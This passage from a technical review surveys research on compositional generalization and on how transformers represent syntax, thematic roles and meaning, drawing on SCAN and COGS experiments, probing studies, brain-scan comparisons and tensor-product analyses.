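The first row rules out the amount of data as the explanation. The second and third suggest that the kind of examples matters. Showing the network more complicated subjects helped only a little, while showing it that the same phrases can be both subjects and objects helped more. Each new kind of phrase that appears in both positions is further evidence that whatever can go in one can go in the other, which is close to what systematicity means.

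The last row is less convincing than the rest because an invented phrase such as *the dog a2 a deck* looks much like *the dog on a deck* with a made-up preposition, and has an almost identical logical formula. The 73.3% is a fairer measure of the effect of natural variety, and it varied by about ten points between runs.

Moisio and colleagues also built 120 variants of SCAN to vary words and structures separately. Accuracy rose from 0–3% to 60–90% as they added more items of the tested kind, about as much for new phrase patterns as for new verbs. Adding items of the other kind could lower accuracy. When the data already had 90 extra verbs, adding 90 phrase patterns lowered accuracy on *jump* from 93% to 76%, probably because the training set stayed the same size and so had fewer examples of each.

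On SLOG, a harder successor to COGS, their changes to the data raised average accuracy only from 27.7% to 47.7%, and accuracy on subjects with relative clauses, as in *the cat that slept*, never rose above a few per cent. Variety in the data therefore explains much of the difference between success and failure in small transformers, but not all of it.

### Combinations that only look new

A high score on new combinations can also come from combinations that aren't really new. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small transformers to apply a series of simple operations to a string of letters. One operation sorts the letters, another keeps only the vowels, and a third returns the most frequent letter. Take the string *banana*:

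- Keep the vowels (*aaa*), take the most frequent letter (*a*), then sort: *a*.
- Take the most frequent letter (*a*), sort, then keep the vowels: *a*.

The two series give the same result for any string whose most frequent letter is a vowel. If the first series is in the training data and the second is in the test data, a network can get the second right on such strings by treating it as the first, without working through the operations.

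When Pruthi and colleagues ensured that no test series was equivalent to one in training, the accuracy of transformers trained only on final answers fell to nearly zero. The test was strict, since they counted two series as equivalent if the two agreed on as little as 1% of strings. Transformers that also trained on the intermediate results had a different weakness, which the first group shared. Both became less accurate the more often the test put familiar operations into positions where they had rarely or never appeared in training.

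SCAN's random split has a similar loophole, because *walk twice* and *walk and walk* call for the same actions. The *jump* test doesn't have this loophole, since no training command produces JUMP JUMP. This may partly explain why scores on the two tests are so far apart.

### Measuring composition in the hidden states

All these tests look at a network's answers. An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, tried to measure directly whether hidden states preserve structure in the way that Montague's equation requires. If they do, there should be some function that turns the vector for *jump* into the vector for *jump twice*, and the same function should turn *walk* into *walk twice*. An and Du fit such a function for each modifier and measure how far its predictions are from the network's actual vectors:

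error = average of ‖vector(*x twice*) − F(vector(*x*))‖²

Researchers trained small transformers on a language like SCAN and inserted up to 15 kinds of meaningless word into the commands. With more of this noise, the error grew and accuracy on new commands fell. Across the noise levels, a curve based on the error accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.73). When the researchers trained networks to keep the error small, accuracy improved significantly (p = 0.023).

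So the measured error does predict mistakes in this setting, but accuracy varied only between about 42% and 47%, so the curve explains most of a small difference. The test commands also had five to twelve verbs, while the training commands had at most two, so this tests length more than new pairings.

The measure also has a problem. An and Du compute the vector for *jump twice* by averaging the vectors for *jump* and *twice*, rather than taking it from a separate place in the network. In the version they use for training, the function receives both vectors, so it could reach zero error by averaging them, whatever the network had learned about *twice*. In the version behind the 73%, the function receives only the verb's vector, so it can't simply average the two, but the result may mostly measure how much the vector for *twice* shifts with its surroundings. Noise plausibly makes the vectors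 for *twice* less stable, and that effect needn't have much to do with composition.

### Large language models

Large language models are hard to test fairly with SCAN. The *jump* test requires a network that was never trained on *jump twice*, and a model trained on much of the internet certainly was. Moisio and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Jabbar and colleagues in which pretrained models easily handled the COGS sentences that small transformers fail on. The training data of such models contains countless subjects like *the pizza in the oven*, so their success doesn't show how they would handle a structure that was new to them.

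Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, avoid the problem by holding nothing back. They show a model all 16 examples of an invented mapping and ask it to write a program that reproduces them. Each input is a string of four letters, each output is a grid of four rows and four columns, and each letter controls four cells of the grid. A model that notices this can write eight short rules, one for each possible letter, while a model that doesn't has to list all 16 examples or guess. The score runs from 0 for a program that is no better than a list to 100 for one with the eight rules and no errors. These are the results for five of the eleven models:

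| Model | Each letter controls a row | Each letter controls a column | Each letter controls four random cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 95.7 | 27.3 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 92.9 | 30.4 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 84.7 | 14.7 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mapping is equally compositional in all three cases, and only the arrangement of the cells differs. A row is a continuous stretch of text, whereas a column's cells are spread over four lines, so the models found the parts when they were easy to see. On random cells, o3-mini almost always wrote a correct program, but by listing the examples, while GPT-4o wrote short programs that were nearly always wrong.

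These models all date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores don't show what the best systems of late 2026 can do. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) give the closest thing to a current assessment in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*. They write that language models can solve superhuman tasks but are "still unreliable" at solving new problems by combining familiar ones, and they cite studies from 2022 to 2026.

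Their own experiments test whether a model can handle longer tasks than it was trained on, a problem that neither separate streams nor practice on many small languages had solved on SCAN. They trained a language model with 30 billion weights on short tasks, such as answering questions about a long list of entries, and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. On its own, the model improved on the short tasks, but much of the improvement didn't carry over to the longer ones. It carried over far better when the model worked inside a "harness", a surrounding program that keeps the long text out of the model's input. The model writes code that cuts the text into pieces, passes each piece to a fresh copy of the model and combines the answers, so each copy gets only a short, familiar task, however long the whole task is.

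Zhang and colleagues call this arrangement "neurosymbolic". The code is the kind of symbol system Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind, and it does the combining that the network does unreliably by itself. The network, rather than a person, writes the code for each task.

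## Who did what to whom

In *the lawyer saved the author*, the lawyer is the agent, who acts, and the author is the patient, whom the action affects. Linguists call these thematic roles. They belong to structural meaning, since either person could plausibly save the other and only the sentence's structure shows who did. Two recent studies compared sentences with the same words but opposite roles, a comparison that the passive pairs in SICK did not allow. Both examined the vectors inside transformers rather than the networks' answers.

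### One sentence and four variants

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, started from 94 active sentences and rewrote each one in four ways. These are the variants of *The lawyer saved the author*:

| Variant | Roles | Syntax | Content words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author was saved by the lawyer | same | different | same |
| The author saved the lawyer | swapped | same | same |
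| The attorney rescued the writer | same | same | near-synonyms |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer | swapped | different | near-synonyms |

The test is whether a network's vector for the original sentence is closer to that of the passive, which describes the same event, or to that of *The author saved the lawyer*, which has the same syntax.

Denning and colleagues studied BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, which have between 110 million and 8 billion weights. All four learned mainly by predicting words in text. To get a single vector for a sentence, the researchers took the hidden state at a position that can draw on the whole sentence. In BERT this was a special marker, and in the other three it was the final full stop. They then computed the cosine similarity of two vectors:

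cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For comparison, 117 people rated pairs of sentences from 1 (completely different) to 100 (identical). Unrelated pairs placed between these made it harder for the raters to guess what the experiment was about.

In all four networks, the swapped sentence was closer to the original than the passive was. The effect was strongest in BERT and weakest in Llama 2, where Denning and colleagues estimate that 77% to 91% of such sentence sets would show it. People instead rated the passive as closer. They rated the swapped sentence as no closer to the original than *The attorney was rescued by the writer*, which also differs from the original in words and syntax.

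Denning and colleagues conclude that syntax influences the vectors more than roles do, but shared words could explain part of this result. *The author saved the lawyer* has exactly the same words as the original, while the passive adds *was* and *by*, so even a sum of word vectors would put the swapped sentence closer to the original than the passive. The networks also placed both of these variants closer to the original than *The attorney rescued the writer*, which suggests that shared words matter a great deal. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of syntax and shared words very well, but it shows that roles influence these vectors less than they influence people's ratings.

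### Little influence is not absence

A role can have almost no effect on overall similarity and still be easy to find. Suppose a sentence vector has 35 numbers, each +1 or −1. Twenty-five depend on the content words, nine on the syntax, and one on whether the lawyer or the author does the saving. The cosine is then the number of matches minus the number of mismatches, divided by 35:

| Compared with *The lawyer saved the author* | Matches | Mismatches | Cosine |
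|---|---|---|---|
| The author was saved by the lawyer | 26 | 9 | 0.49 |
| The author saved the lawyer | 34 | 1 | 0.94 |

The similarities follow syntax, just as in the experiment, but a later layer could still read the roles perfectly from one number.

Denning and colleagues saw this possibility and looked for roles in parts of the network. They wrote 50 new sets of sentences about giving, such as *The man gave the woman the milk*. Each set has twelve constructions, including *The woman was given the milk by the man* and *It was the milk that the man gave to the woman*, each in two versions that differ in who gives. This variety makes it harder for a classifier to succeed by checking for *by* and comparing the order of the nouns, which could be enough if the set had only simple actives and passives.

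For each pair of sentences, they subtracted one vector from the other and trained a linear classifier to tell from the difference whether the roles were the same or opposite. They trained it on ten constructions and tested it on the remaining two, in all 66 possible splits. Guessing would score 50%, and most layers stayed below 60%. Layer 5 of GPT-2 did best, averaging somewhere between 59% and 67%. Its scores on individual splits ranged from 32% to 99.5%, so what the classifier learned worked for some constructions and not for others.

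The method may have made roles seem harder to find than they are. In the 35-number example, subtracting one sentence's role number from another's gives 0 if the roles match, and +2 or −2 if they are opposite. A linear classifier has a single cut-off, so it can't put 0 on one side and both +2 and −2 on the other. Unless the pairs come in a consistent order, it will get at most about three in four pairs right, however clearly each vector records the roles. Some splits reached 99.5%, so this problem can't account for all the low scores.

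The results were better for attention heads, the parts of a transformer that set how much each word draws on each of the others. BERT has 144 of them. Denning and colleagues recorded the weights that each head placed between the verb and the nouns, and trained a similar classifier on these weights. The best head reached 79% accuracy. Its accuracy fell only slightly as the syntax of the two sentences diverged, from 80.1% when the researchers counted no differences to 78.4% when they counted three. In most constructions, the verb put more weight on the agent than on the patient, wherever the two appeared in the sentence. The researchers tested only BERT in this way because the other three networks can't use later words when processing a word.

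This is good evidence that BERT identifies the agent. It doesn't show that BERT uses the result, because nobody switched the attention head off to see what would change. The comparison with hidden states is also uneven, because one classifier received attention weights the researchers had picked out for the relevant words, while the other received only one vector for the whole sentence.

Denning and colleagues compare the 79% with a human figure of 70.3%, but that figure is the share of people who rated a pair with the same roles higher than a pair with opposite roles. No one asked them who gave the milk, and they would surely have done better on that question.

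Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, looked for roles in the vectors of individual words. They trained four small transformers to predict words in Wikipedia articles, froze their layers, and then trained a linear layer to mark the words in a sentence that answer a question such as *Who took a walk?* The networks scored from 36.4 to 44.7 on a scale where 100 means that the marked words match the right answer exactly. The same designs with untrained layers scored from 24.2 to 26.1, so predicting words had taught the layers something that helps in finding roles.

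It is hard to say how much of this is structural. The input vectors for words could still change during the second round of training, though the same was true of the untrained networks. The sentences were also ordinary ones, in which a reader can often guess the roles from the meanings of the words, such as that a dog takes a walk and not the reverse. Retraining the whole network raised the scores to between 44.6 and 65.8, so much of what the task needs was missing from the frozen layers or hard to extract from them.

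### Comparing sentence vectors with brain scans

People's ratings are conscious judgements, which might differ from how people represent a sentence while reading it. In *When word order matters*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025) therefore compared language models with brain activity. (This is James Fodor, not Jerry Fodor, who made the systematicity argument in 1988.) The journal eLife published the study with its reviews, and the researchers revised it in May 2026.

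They wrote 108 sentences in six groups of 18. Each group starts from a sentence such as *The cameraman brought the equipment to the director*. Some variants add details such as a time or place, some replace a noun or the verb, and others swap the roles, as in *The director brought the cameraman to the equipment*. Thirty people read the sentences in a scanner, most of them four times each. The scanner measured activity in voxels, cubes of brain tissue 1.6 millimetres wide.

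A list of voxel activities and a model's sentence vector have different lengths, and nothing says which voxel should correspond to which number. Representational similarity analysis avoids this difficulty by comparing similarities instead of the lists themselves:

1. For each person, list the activity of the voxels for every sentence.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of the lists for every pair of sentences. With 108 sentences, there are 5,778 pairs.
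3. Compute the similarity of the same pairs according to the model.
4. Rank the pairs from most to least similar, once for the brain and once for the model. Correlate the two rankings, adjusting for differences in sentence length.
5. Average the correlations over the 30 people.

A correlation of 1 would mean that the brain and the model order the pairs identically, and 0 that their orders are unrelated. A negative correlation would mean that pairs that are similar in the model tend to be different in the brain. The important pairs are the 918 within the six groups, because their vocabulary overlaps so much.

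Fodor and colleagues concentrated on four kinds of model. One averages the word vectors and ignores word order. Another is a set of five transformers, whose correlations they averaged. A third turns each sentence into a graph of who does what and counts the pieces that two graphs share.

The last, which they built themselves, compares sentences role by role. It sorts the words into eight roles, such as verb, agent, patient and location, and averages the word vectors within each role. A role that occurs in both sentences contributes 0.5 plus the cosine of its two vectors. The verb has a weight of 3, the main participants 2 each, and details such as time and place 0.5.

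The lawyer and the author can show how this works. Suppose that the word vectors for *lawyer* and *author* have a cosine of 0.3. In the original and its passive, the verb, agent and patient all match, so each contributes 1.5, and so does the weighted average. If the roles are swapped, the verb still contributes 1.5, but the agent and patient contribute only 0.8 each:

(3 × 1.5 + 2 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.8) / 7 = 1.1

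A word average that leaves out *was* and *by*, as the one in this study would, gives both pairs a perfect similarity of 1.

Fodor and colleagues also collected similarity ratings of all the pairs online, from 486 people whose answers passed an attention check. These are the correlations for the 918 pairs, with the brain results taken from the regions that respond most to language:

| Model | With brain activity | With people's ratings |
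|---|---|---|
| Word average | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Graph | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Role-based model | 0.070 | 0.698 |

Before the experiment, Fodor and colleagues predicted that the role-based model would match the brain best and the word average worst, with the transformers in between. The word average did so badly because they built many sentence pairs that have nearly the same words but differ a lot in meaning, and a model that relies on words ranks many of these pairs in the wrong order. The transformers did much better, which suggests that their vectors respond to structure, though less than the brain does.

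But all the correlations with the brain data are small, and people's own ratings barely correlated with it at all. By this measure, the role-based model represents sentence meaning better than human judgement does, which is hard to believe. The ratings are probably the better guide to meaning, and the transformers matched them only slightly less well than the role-based model did.

Fodor and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to rate the pairs, with much the same instructions as the human raters. Its ratings correlated with theirs at 0.838, higher than any other method's. GPT-4, itself a transformer, also identified the roles for the role-based model, so the model that beat the other transformers relied on a transformer to tell who did what to whom.

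### The eLife reviews

One of the reviewers of *When word order matters* objected that a low correlation doesn't show that transformers fail to encode syntax, because they might encode it along with much else, in a form this analysis doesn't pick up. Fodor and colleagues agreed. They claim only that the similarities between transformer vectors differ from those between patterns of brain activity, and they revised the paper to make this clearer.

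Another reviewer pointed out that a transformer matched the brain best when the analysis included all 5,778 pairs. Fodor and colleagues replied that the full set wasn't their main interest, since word content is enough to tell most of the pairs apart. The same reviewer worried that the results partly reflected how the sentences looked on the screen, because the graph model matched the visual cortex best of all. In response, Fodor and colleagues adjusted for similarity in the visual cortex. This reduced the transformers' correlations much more than those of the role-based and graph models, and the transformers then fell behind even on the full set. The reviewer still noted that the adjustment weakened the results for the role-based and graph models too.

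The choice of similarity measure also matters a great deal, since the same graphs gave a positive correlation under one measure and a negative one under another. Fodor and colleagues accept that each score reflects both the model and the measure, and consider this mostly unavoidable when the models are so different. They attribute the poor match between ratings and brain activity to the difference in tasks, because the raters compared two sentences side by side while the people in the scanner read one at a time.

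They turned down a request to analyse the swapped pairs separately, saying that this would leave too few pairs and that the comparison across kinds of pairs is what matters. The separate analysis would still have been useful, because swapped pairs are the most direct test of roles. The editors called the evidence "solid" but said some analyses could be more thorough.

### Asking the models

Denning and colleagues chose not to ask their networks about roles, because a network might represent who saved whom but fail to process the question, or might answer correctly by using a shortcut. Their networks were also old. BERT dates from 2018, GPT-2 from 2019, and Llama 2 and Persimmon from 2023, and none had the later training on human feedback that makes a model good at answering questions. Two of the five transformers in the eLife study, ERNIE 2.0 and SentBERT, date from 2019.

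Their worry about questions seems justified for small models. Spaulding, Ahmed and Martin (2025), in *On the Role of Semantic Proto-roles in Semantic Analysis*, gave models a sentence, a verb and a phrase, and asked which of the verb's roles the phrase fills. Llama 2 chose correctly 25.3% of the time, well below the 36.9% for random guessing. A score that low suggests the model had more trouble with the instructions than with roles. GPT-4o got 87.0% on the same test. On a larger set of 44,609 phrases, it got between 85.9% and 94.2%, depending on how Spaulding and colleagues asked the question.

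GPT-4o did much worse, scoring below 25%, when it also had to find the verbs and phrases itself, mainly because of mistakes in those earlier steps. Its errors on roles depended somewhat on syntax. In a sentence about wineskins that *would break*, it usually labelled the wineskins as the agent. Half of the patients it missed were the subject of their sentence, which is usually the agent.

Newer models can handle much harder syntax. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, tested people and language models on sentences such as *The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat*. GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 were right on 98% of such items when asked whom the student liked (the teacher). People were right on 32%, but they saw each word for less than half a second and had five seconds to answer.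 The task is also easier than it looks, because a model can answer from the phrase *the teacher that the student liked* alone.

The same models had more trouble with sentences that are easy to misread at first. After *While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods*, Amouyal and colleagues asked whether the man hunted the deer. They count "no" as correct, since the deer is the subject of *ran*. GPT-5 got 32% of these right with little reasoning and 87% with more. The improvement suggests that GPT-5 can often find the right structure when it reasons more, although "yes" is an understandable answer, since a man who hunts near a deer may well be hunting it.

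All these questions use familiar verbs, so a model could have learned how active and passive correspond separately for each verb. Wilson and Frank (2026), in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, ruled this out with an invented verb, *blorked*. In one experiment, only white things could blork and only red things could be blorked, a pattern that fits no English verb. People learned this from twelve active sentence frames and then placed the nouns about as accurately in passives, such as *The ___ has always been blorked by the ___*, as in actives. BERT, GPT-2 and four other small models, trained further on the same frames, were clearly less accurate on passives. The models succeeded only when people blorked drinks, which allowed the verb to mean something like *drink*.

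This resembles the SCAN test with *jump*, in which a network had to use a new verb in constructions it knew from other verbs. Like the networks in that test, these models seem to carry over what they know about similar words more readily than they apply a general rule. The extra training may also have lowered their accuracy, because it used only active sentences. A model could fit those by learning that white things come first, which gives the wrong answer in every passive. The largest model had 2.8 billion weights, so the experiment doesn't show how the leading systems would do with *blorked*.

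## Separate traces of syntax and meaning in DeepSeek-V3

Two sentence vectors can be similar because the sentences share words, syntax or meaning, and a similarity score alone can't distinguish between these causes. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) tried to separate them in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*. They worked mainly with DeepSeek-V3, an open language model with 671 billion weights.

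### Averaging sentences that share one thing

If many sentences share one property and differ in everything else, the average of their vectors should keep the shared part, while the differences mostly cancel out.

To isolate syntax, Acevedo and colleagues averaged the model's representations of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech. *We must carefully observe the rules* and *We can barely see the stars* both consist of a pronoun, a modal verb, an adverb, a verb, an article and a plural noun, but their meanings are unrelated. To isolate meaning, they averaged the representations of each sentence's translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish. The data contain about 2,000 English sentences of six to ten words, with 96 sequences of parts of speech.

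They then removed from each sentence's vector *X* the part that lies in the direction of the average *S*:

X without S = X − (X · S / |S|²) S

The fraction measures how much of *S* there is in *X*. Suppose that vectors have three numbers, and that three sentences with the same syntax have the vectors (4, 2, −1), (4, −1, −1) and (4, −1, 2). Their average is (4, 0, 0). Here is what happens when we remove it from two more sentences with that syntax and leave a paraphrase of the first one alone:

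| Sentence | Vector before | Vector after |
|---|---|---|
| We must carefully observe the rules | (4, 3, 0) | (0, 3, 0) |
| We can barely see the stars | (4, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 3) |
| The rules must be followed with care | (−4, 3, 0) | (−4, 3, 0) |

The cosine similarity between the first two sentences falls from 0.64 to 0. The similarity between the first sentence and its paraphrase rises from −0.28 to 0.6, because their different syntax no longer masks their shared meaning.

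Subtracting the whole average would be simpler, but it can make dissimilar vectors similar. The vectors (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3) have a cosine of 0 and no component along *S*. If we subtract (4, 0, 0) from both, they become (−4, 3, 0) and (−4, 0, 3), with a cosine of 0.64. The formula leaves the original vectors unchanged. Acevedo and colleagues saw this false similarity in DeepSeek-V3 when they subtracted the vector of a Spanish translation from the vectors of both a sentence and its paraphrase.

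### How far the two signals separate

They measured similarity by checking whether sentences that are close together have partners (sentences with the same syntax, or paraphrases) that are also close together. The score is 1 if the nearest neighbours always match and 0 if they are unrelated.

Sentences with the same syntax scored above 0.7 in every layer when the researchers joined the vectors of the last six tokens (words or pieces of words) end to end. Averaging the vectors instead, which discards the order of the tokens, lowered the score but kept it above 0.4. Paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high in the central ones, with no clear drop until the last layer. So the syntax signal is strong in almost every layer, while the meaning signal takes several layers to build up.

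Removing the matching average considerably lowered both kinds of similarity, with similarity in meaning falling mostly in the middle layers. Removing averages taken from unrelated sentences generally had a smaller effect, but it still strongly affected syntactic similarity in the middle layers, which Acevedo and colleagues could not explain.

Removing the meaning average barely changed the similarity between sentences with the same syntax. Removing the syntax average made paraphrases less similar, but removing the meaning average reduced their similarity more. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that the syntax average carries information that meaning depends on, such as each noun's position relative to the verb.

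Two further tests put numbers on the separation. In one, a linear classifier had to identify which of the 96 sequences a sentence followed. The other searched all the paraphrases for the three closest to a sentence, and counted how often the right one was among them. These are the best scores across all layers:

| Average removed | Syntax identified | Paraphrase found |
|---|---|---|
| none | 85% | 85% |
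| meaning | 85% | 66% |
| syntax | 10% | 90% |
| meaning of an unrelated sentence | 85% | 83% |
| a different syntax | 81% | 85% |

The fall to 10% is partly a result of the test's design, so the separation may be less clean than it looks. The classifier was trained on intact vectors, and the removal deletes the direction that best identifies a sentence's own syntax. A classifier trained on the altered vectors might find other traces of syntax. The 66% is more informative because it means that much of what links a sentence to its paraphrase lies outside the average of its translations.

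The two measures also give conflicting results. Removing syntax made paraphrases easier to find, as in the example with three numbers, but lowered their neighbour score. Acevedo and colleagues take the lower score as a hint that syntax may be autonomous, in the sense that it works independently of meaning while meaning depends on syntax. That seems premature, because the direction of the effect depends on the measure.

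Together, the two averages account for at most about 40% of the squared length of a sentence vector in the central layers. It is not known what the rest encodes. Results were broadly similar in two smaller models, Qwen2-7b and Gemma3-12b. Pythia's developers saved copies of the model during training. In those copies, the syntax share peaked very early in training, at up to about half the squared length, and the meaning share grew later.

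"Syntax" in this study is a sequence of parts of speech, which doesn't always determine how the words group. In *I ate the mango with a spoon*, the last three words go with the verb *ate*. In *I liked the twist in the plot*, which has the same sequence, they go with the noun *twist*. "Semantics" is whatever translation preserves, which includes both word content and structural meaning. Since most of the sentences are about different things, a network could match many paraphrases by topic without tracking who did what. The study gives good evidence that syntax and content are partly separable, but it doesn't distinguish word content from structural meaning.

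### Recovering a tree from distances

A structural probe tests for grouping, which a sequence of parts of speech can miss. John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced the method in 2019. It uses dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on. In *the lawyer saved the author*, each *the* links to its noun and both nouns link to *saved*. The distance between two words is the number of links between them, so *lawyer* and *author* are two links apart and the two *the*s are four apart.

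As *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) explains, the probe learns a single matrix *B* that transforms the word vectors so that their distances match those in the tree:

|B(x_i − x_j)|² ≈ number of links between words i and j

If each link is a step of length 1 perpendicular to all the others, the squared distance between two words equals the number of links between them, by Pythagoras' theorem. Two links cover a straight-line distance of √2, whose square is 2, and four links cover a distance of 2, whose square is 4. The probe is trained on sentences with known trees. For a new sentence, it computes all the distances between words and joins the words with the set of links that has the smallest total length.

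Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, applied this method to five transformers. The probes recovered between 76.2% and 81.5% of the links in newspaper sentences. BERT scored highest, above GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights. The probe recovered 9.3% of the links from a transformer trained on sentences with shuffled words, so it can't be building the trees from the words alone.

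Vigneaux and colleagues then scored each of 42 grammatical relations separately. Fixed phrases such as *as well as* scored near the top, as did the link between a passive verb and its *was*. Links between clauses scored near the bottom, such as the one between *burned* and *forgot* in a sentence about cookies that burned because someone forgot them. Clauses of this kind are about as common in the data as passives, so frequency doesn't explain the gap.

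The distance between the two words explains much more. The words in a fixed phrase are usually neighbours, whereas about a tenth of the links to such clauses span 17 words or more. In a statistical model of the scores, doubling the distance lowers a relation's score by about 17 percentage points. The other important factor is the variety of heads (the words that the others depend on), with more varied heads going with lower scores. These two factors, together with how much the distance varies, account for 74% of the differences in score between relations.

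If the network represented "object of a verb" as a fully abstract relation, the choice of verb and its distance from the object should matter little. Vigneaux and colleagues therefore take their result to measure how limited the abstraction is. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) had asked whether structural probes find abstract syntax or rely on cues such as distance, and they seem to do some of both. Accuracy hardly falls with distance for links like the one between *think* and *needs* in *I think he needs cookies*. People also find long links harder to process, so a loss over distance doesn't rule out real syntax.

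A more basic limitation is that the recovered tree's links have no direction or label. The tree links *saved* to both nouns in *The lawyer saved the author* and in *The author saved the lawyer*, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that the network represents who saved whom.

### Fillers bound to roles

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested for this kind of information with a method called DISCOVER. It builds on the tensor-product representations that Paul Smolensky, one of the paper's authors, had proposed in the debate over systematicity. A structure consists of fillers, such as words, and the roles they occupy, such as subject and object. Each filler has a vector *f* and each role a vector *r*, and the whole structure gets the vector

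E = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

The tensor product ⊗ multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role, giving a grid of numbers. *W* and *b* can stretch, rotate and shift the sum of the grids, so the final vector may not look orderly to a person.

Let *lawyer* be (1, 2), *author* be (3, 1), the subject role (1, 1) and the object role (1, −1). Leaving out the verb, and writing each grid row by row, we get:

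| Sentence | Subject | Object | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lawyer saved the author | [1 1; 2 2] | [3 −3; 1 −1] | [4 −2; 3 1] |
| The author saved the lawyer | [3 3; 1 1] | [1 −1; 2 −2] | [4 2; 3 −1] |

Multiplying each row of the sum by (½, ½) and adding the products gives the subject. For the first sentence, 4 × ½ − 2 × ½ = 1 and 3 × ½ + 1 × ½ = 2, so the result is (1, 2), the vector for *lawyer*. The second sentence gives (3, 1), the vector for *author*. Zhang and McCoy (2026) point out in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* that a linear classifier performs the same kind of operation, so vectors with this structure would explain why such classifiers often succeed.

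McCoy and colleagues first tried DISCOVER on a small network that reverses lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. The first half of the network reads the list and compresses it into a single vector, and the second half writes the answer from that vector. DISCOVER learns filler vectors, role vectors, *W* and *b* so that the formula's vectors are as close as possible to the network's own. The researchers then gave the formula's vectors to the second half. When the roles gave each letter's position from both ends of the list, the answers were at least 99.98% correct in each of ten networks.

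The formula gave poor results on this task when roles counted only from the left or when all letters shared a single role. Roles based on a letter's two neighbours did worse than positions counted from both ends, although there were 729 neighbour roles and only 21 position roles. The formula's success therefore doesn't come just from having many numbers to adjust.

They next examined the full stop at the end of a sentence in seven large language models. For simple sentences such as *The spy helped the poet*, a separate network, trained to reconstruct the sentence from the full stop's vector, was always right, even when the formula supplied the vector. So the vector records who helped whom, at least in sentences of a fixed form. For sentences with varied syntax, word-order positions fitted the vectors better than syntactic positions did. This may be why Denning and colleagues had trouble reading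 roles from similar vectors across active and passive sentences, where the same word order can mean opposite things.

### Readable and used information

The network that reconstructed those sentences was separate from the language model. Its success shows that the language model contains the information, but the model might never use it. This objection applies to every classifier and probe.

A classifier may not be reading the property it appears to read. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical categories that really recognises individual words, which tend to belong to particular categories. In vision models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that classifiers could read the count from the object vectors in the final layer, but replacing those vectors did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed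 the answer, although classifiers could read little of the count there. In a language model that judged statements true or false, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that many of the features a probe relied on had little effect on the model's answers, though a smaller set mattered to both the probe and the answers.

The remedy is to change the vectors and see what the model does. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes an early version of this method by Elazar and colleagues, who found the direction a classifier used to detect a property, removed that direction from the vectors, and measured how the model's performance changed.

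Vigneaux and colleagues changed nothing inside their models, and they acknowledge that nobody has proved that the models use the syntax their probes find. Acevedo and colleagues altered vectors but only measured the altered vectors. They never had DeepSeek-V3 generate text from them, so the study doesn't show that the model uses either average.

McCoy and colleagues did let a model continue. They gave six tasks to GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI with 20 billion weights. Three were grammatical: making a sentence passive, changing its tense, and turning it into a question. The others were solving syllogisms, doing arithmetic, and predicting the output of computer code. In every layer, they replaced the vectors for the problem's words and symbols with vectors from the formula, and GPT-OSS wrote its answer from those.

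With roles designed for each task, the model's accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of the original on all six tasks. With its own vectors, the model was least accurate on syllogisms, at 76%, followed by the passive, at 94%. The formula worked best when each word's vector also included all the earlier words and their roles.

They also edited single parts of the structure. To move *polite* from the object to the subject, they changed the vectors like this:

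new E = E − W(polite ⊗ object adjective) + W(polite ⊗ subject adjective)

After this edit, GPT-OSS treated *The economists stopped the polite tourists* as if it were *The polite economists stopped the tourists*. Such edits produced the intended answer 98.0% of the time for adjectives, 95.8% for relative clauses and 89.2% for prepositional phrases. The average over 31 kinds of edit, including those for logic and arithmetic, was 90.3%. Edits that followed the word order but ignored the sentence structure had low accuracy, so the model wasn't just using word positions.

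When the researchers replaced one word with another, editing only that word's vector was nearly enough. Moving a word to a new role worked much less well unless they also edited the vectors of other words. GPT-OSS apparently stores a word's identity mostly in that word's vector and spreads the structure across the sentence.

This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because the edits changed the model's output as predicted. But the researchers supplied the roles by analysing each sentence with a separate procedure, and the sentences came from a small grammar. The formula describes the vectors GPT-OSS ends up with, but not how the model works out that an adjective belongs to the subject.

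### Orderly vectors and new combinations

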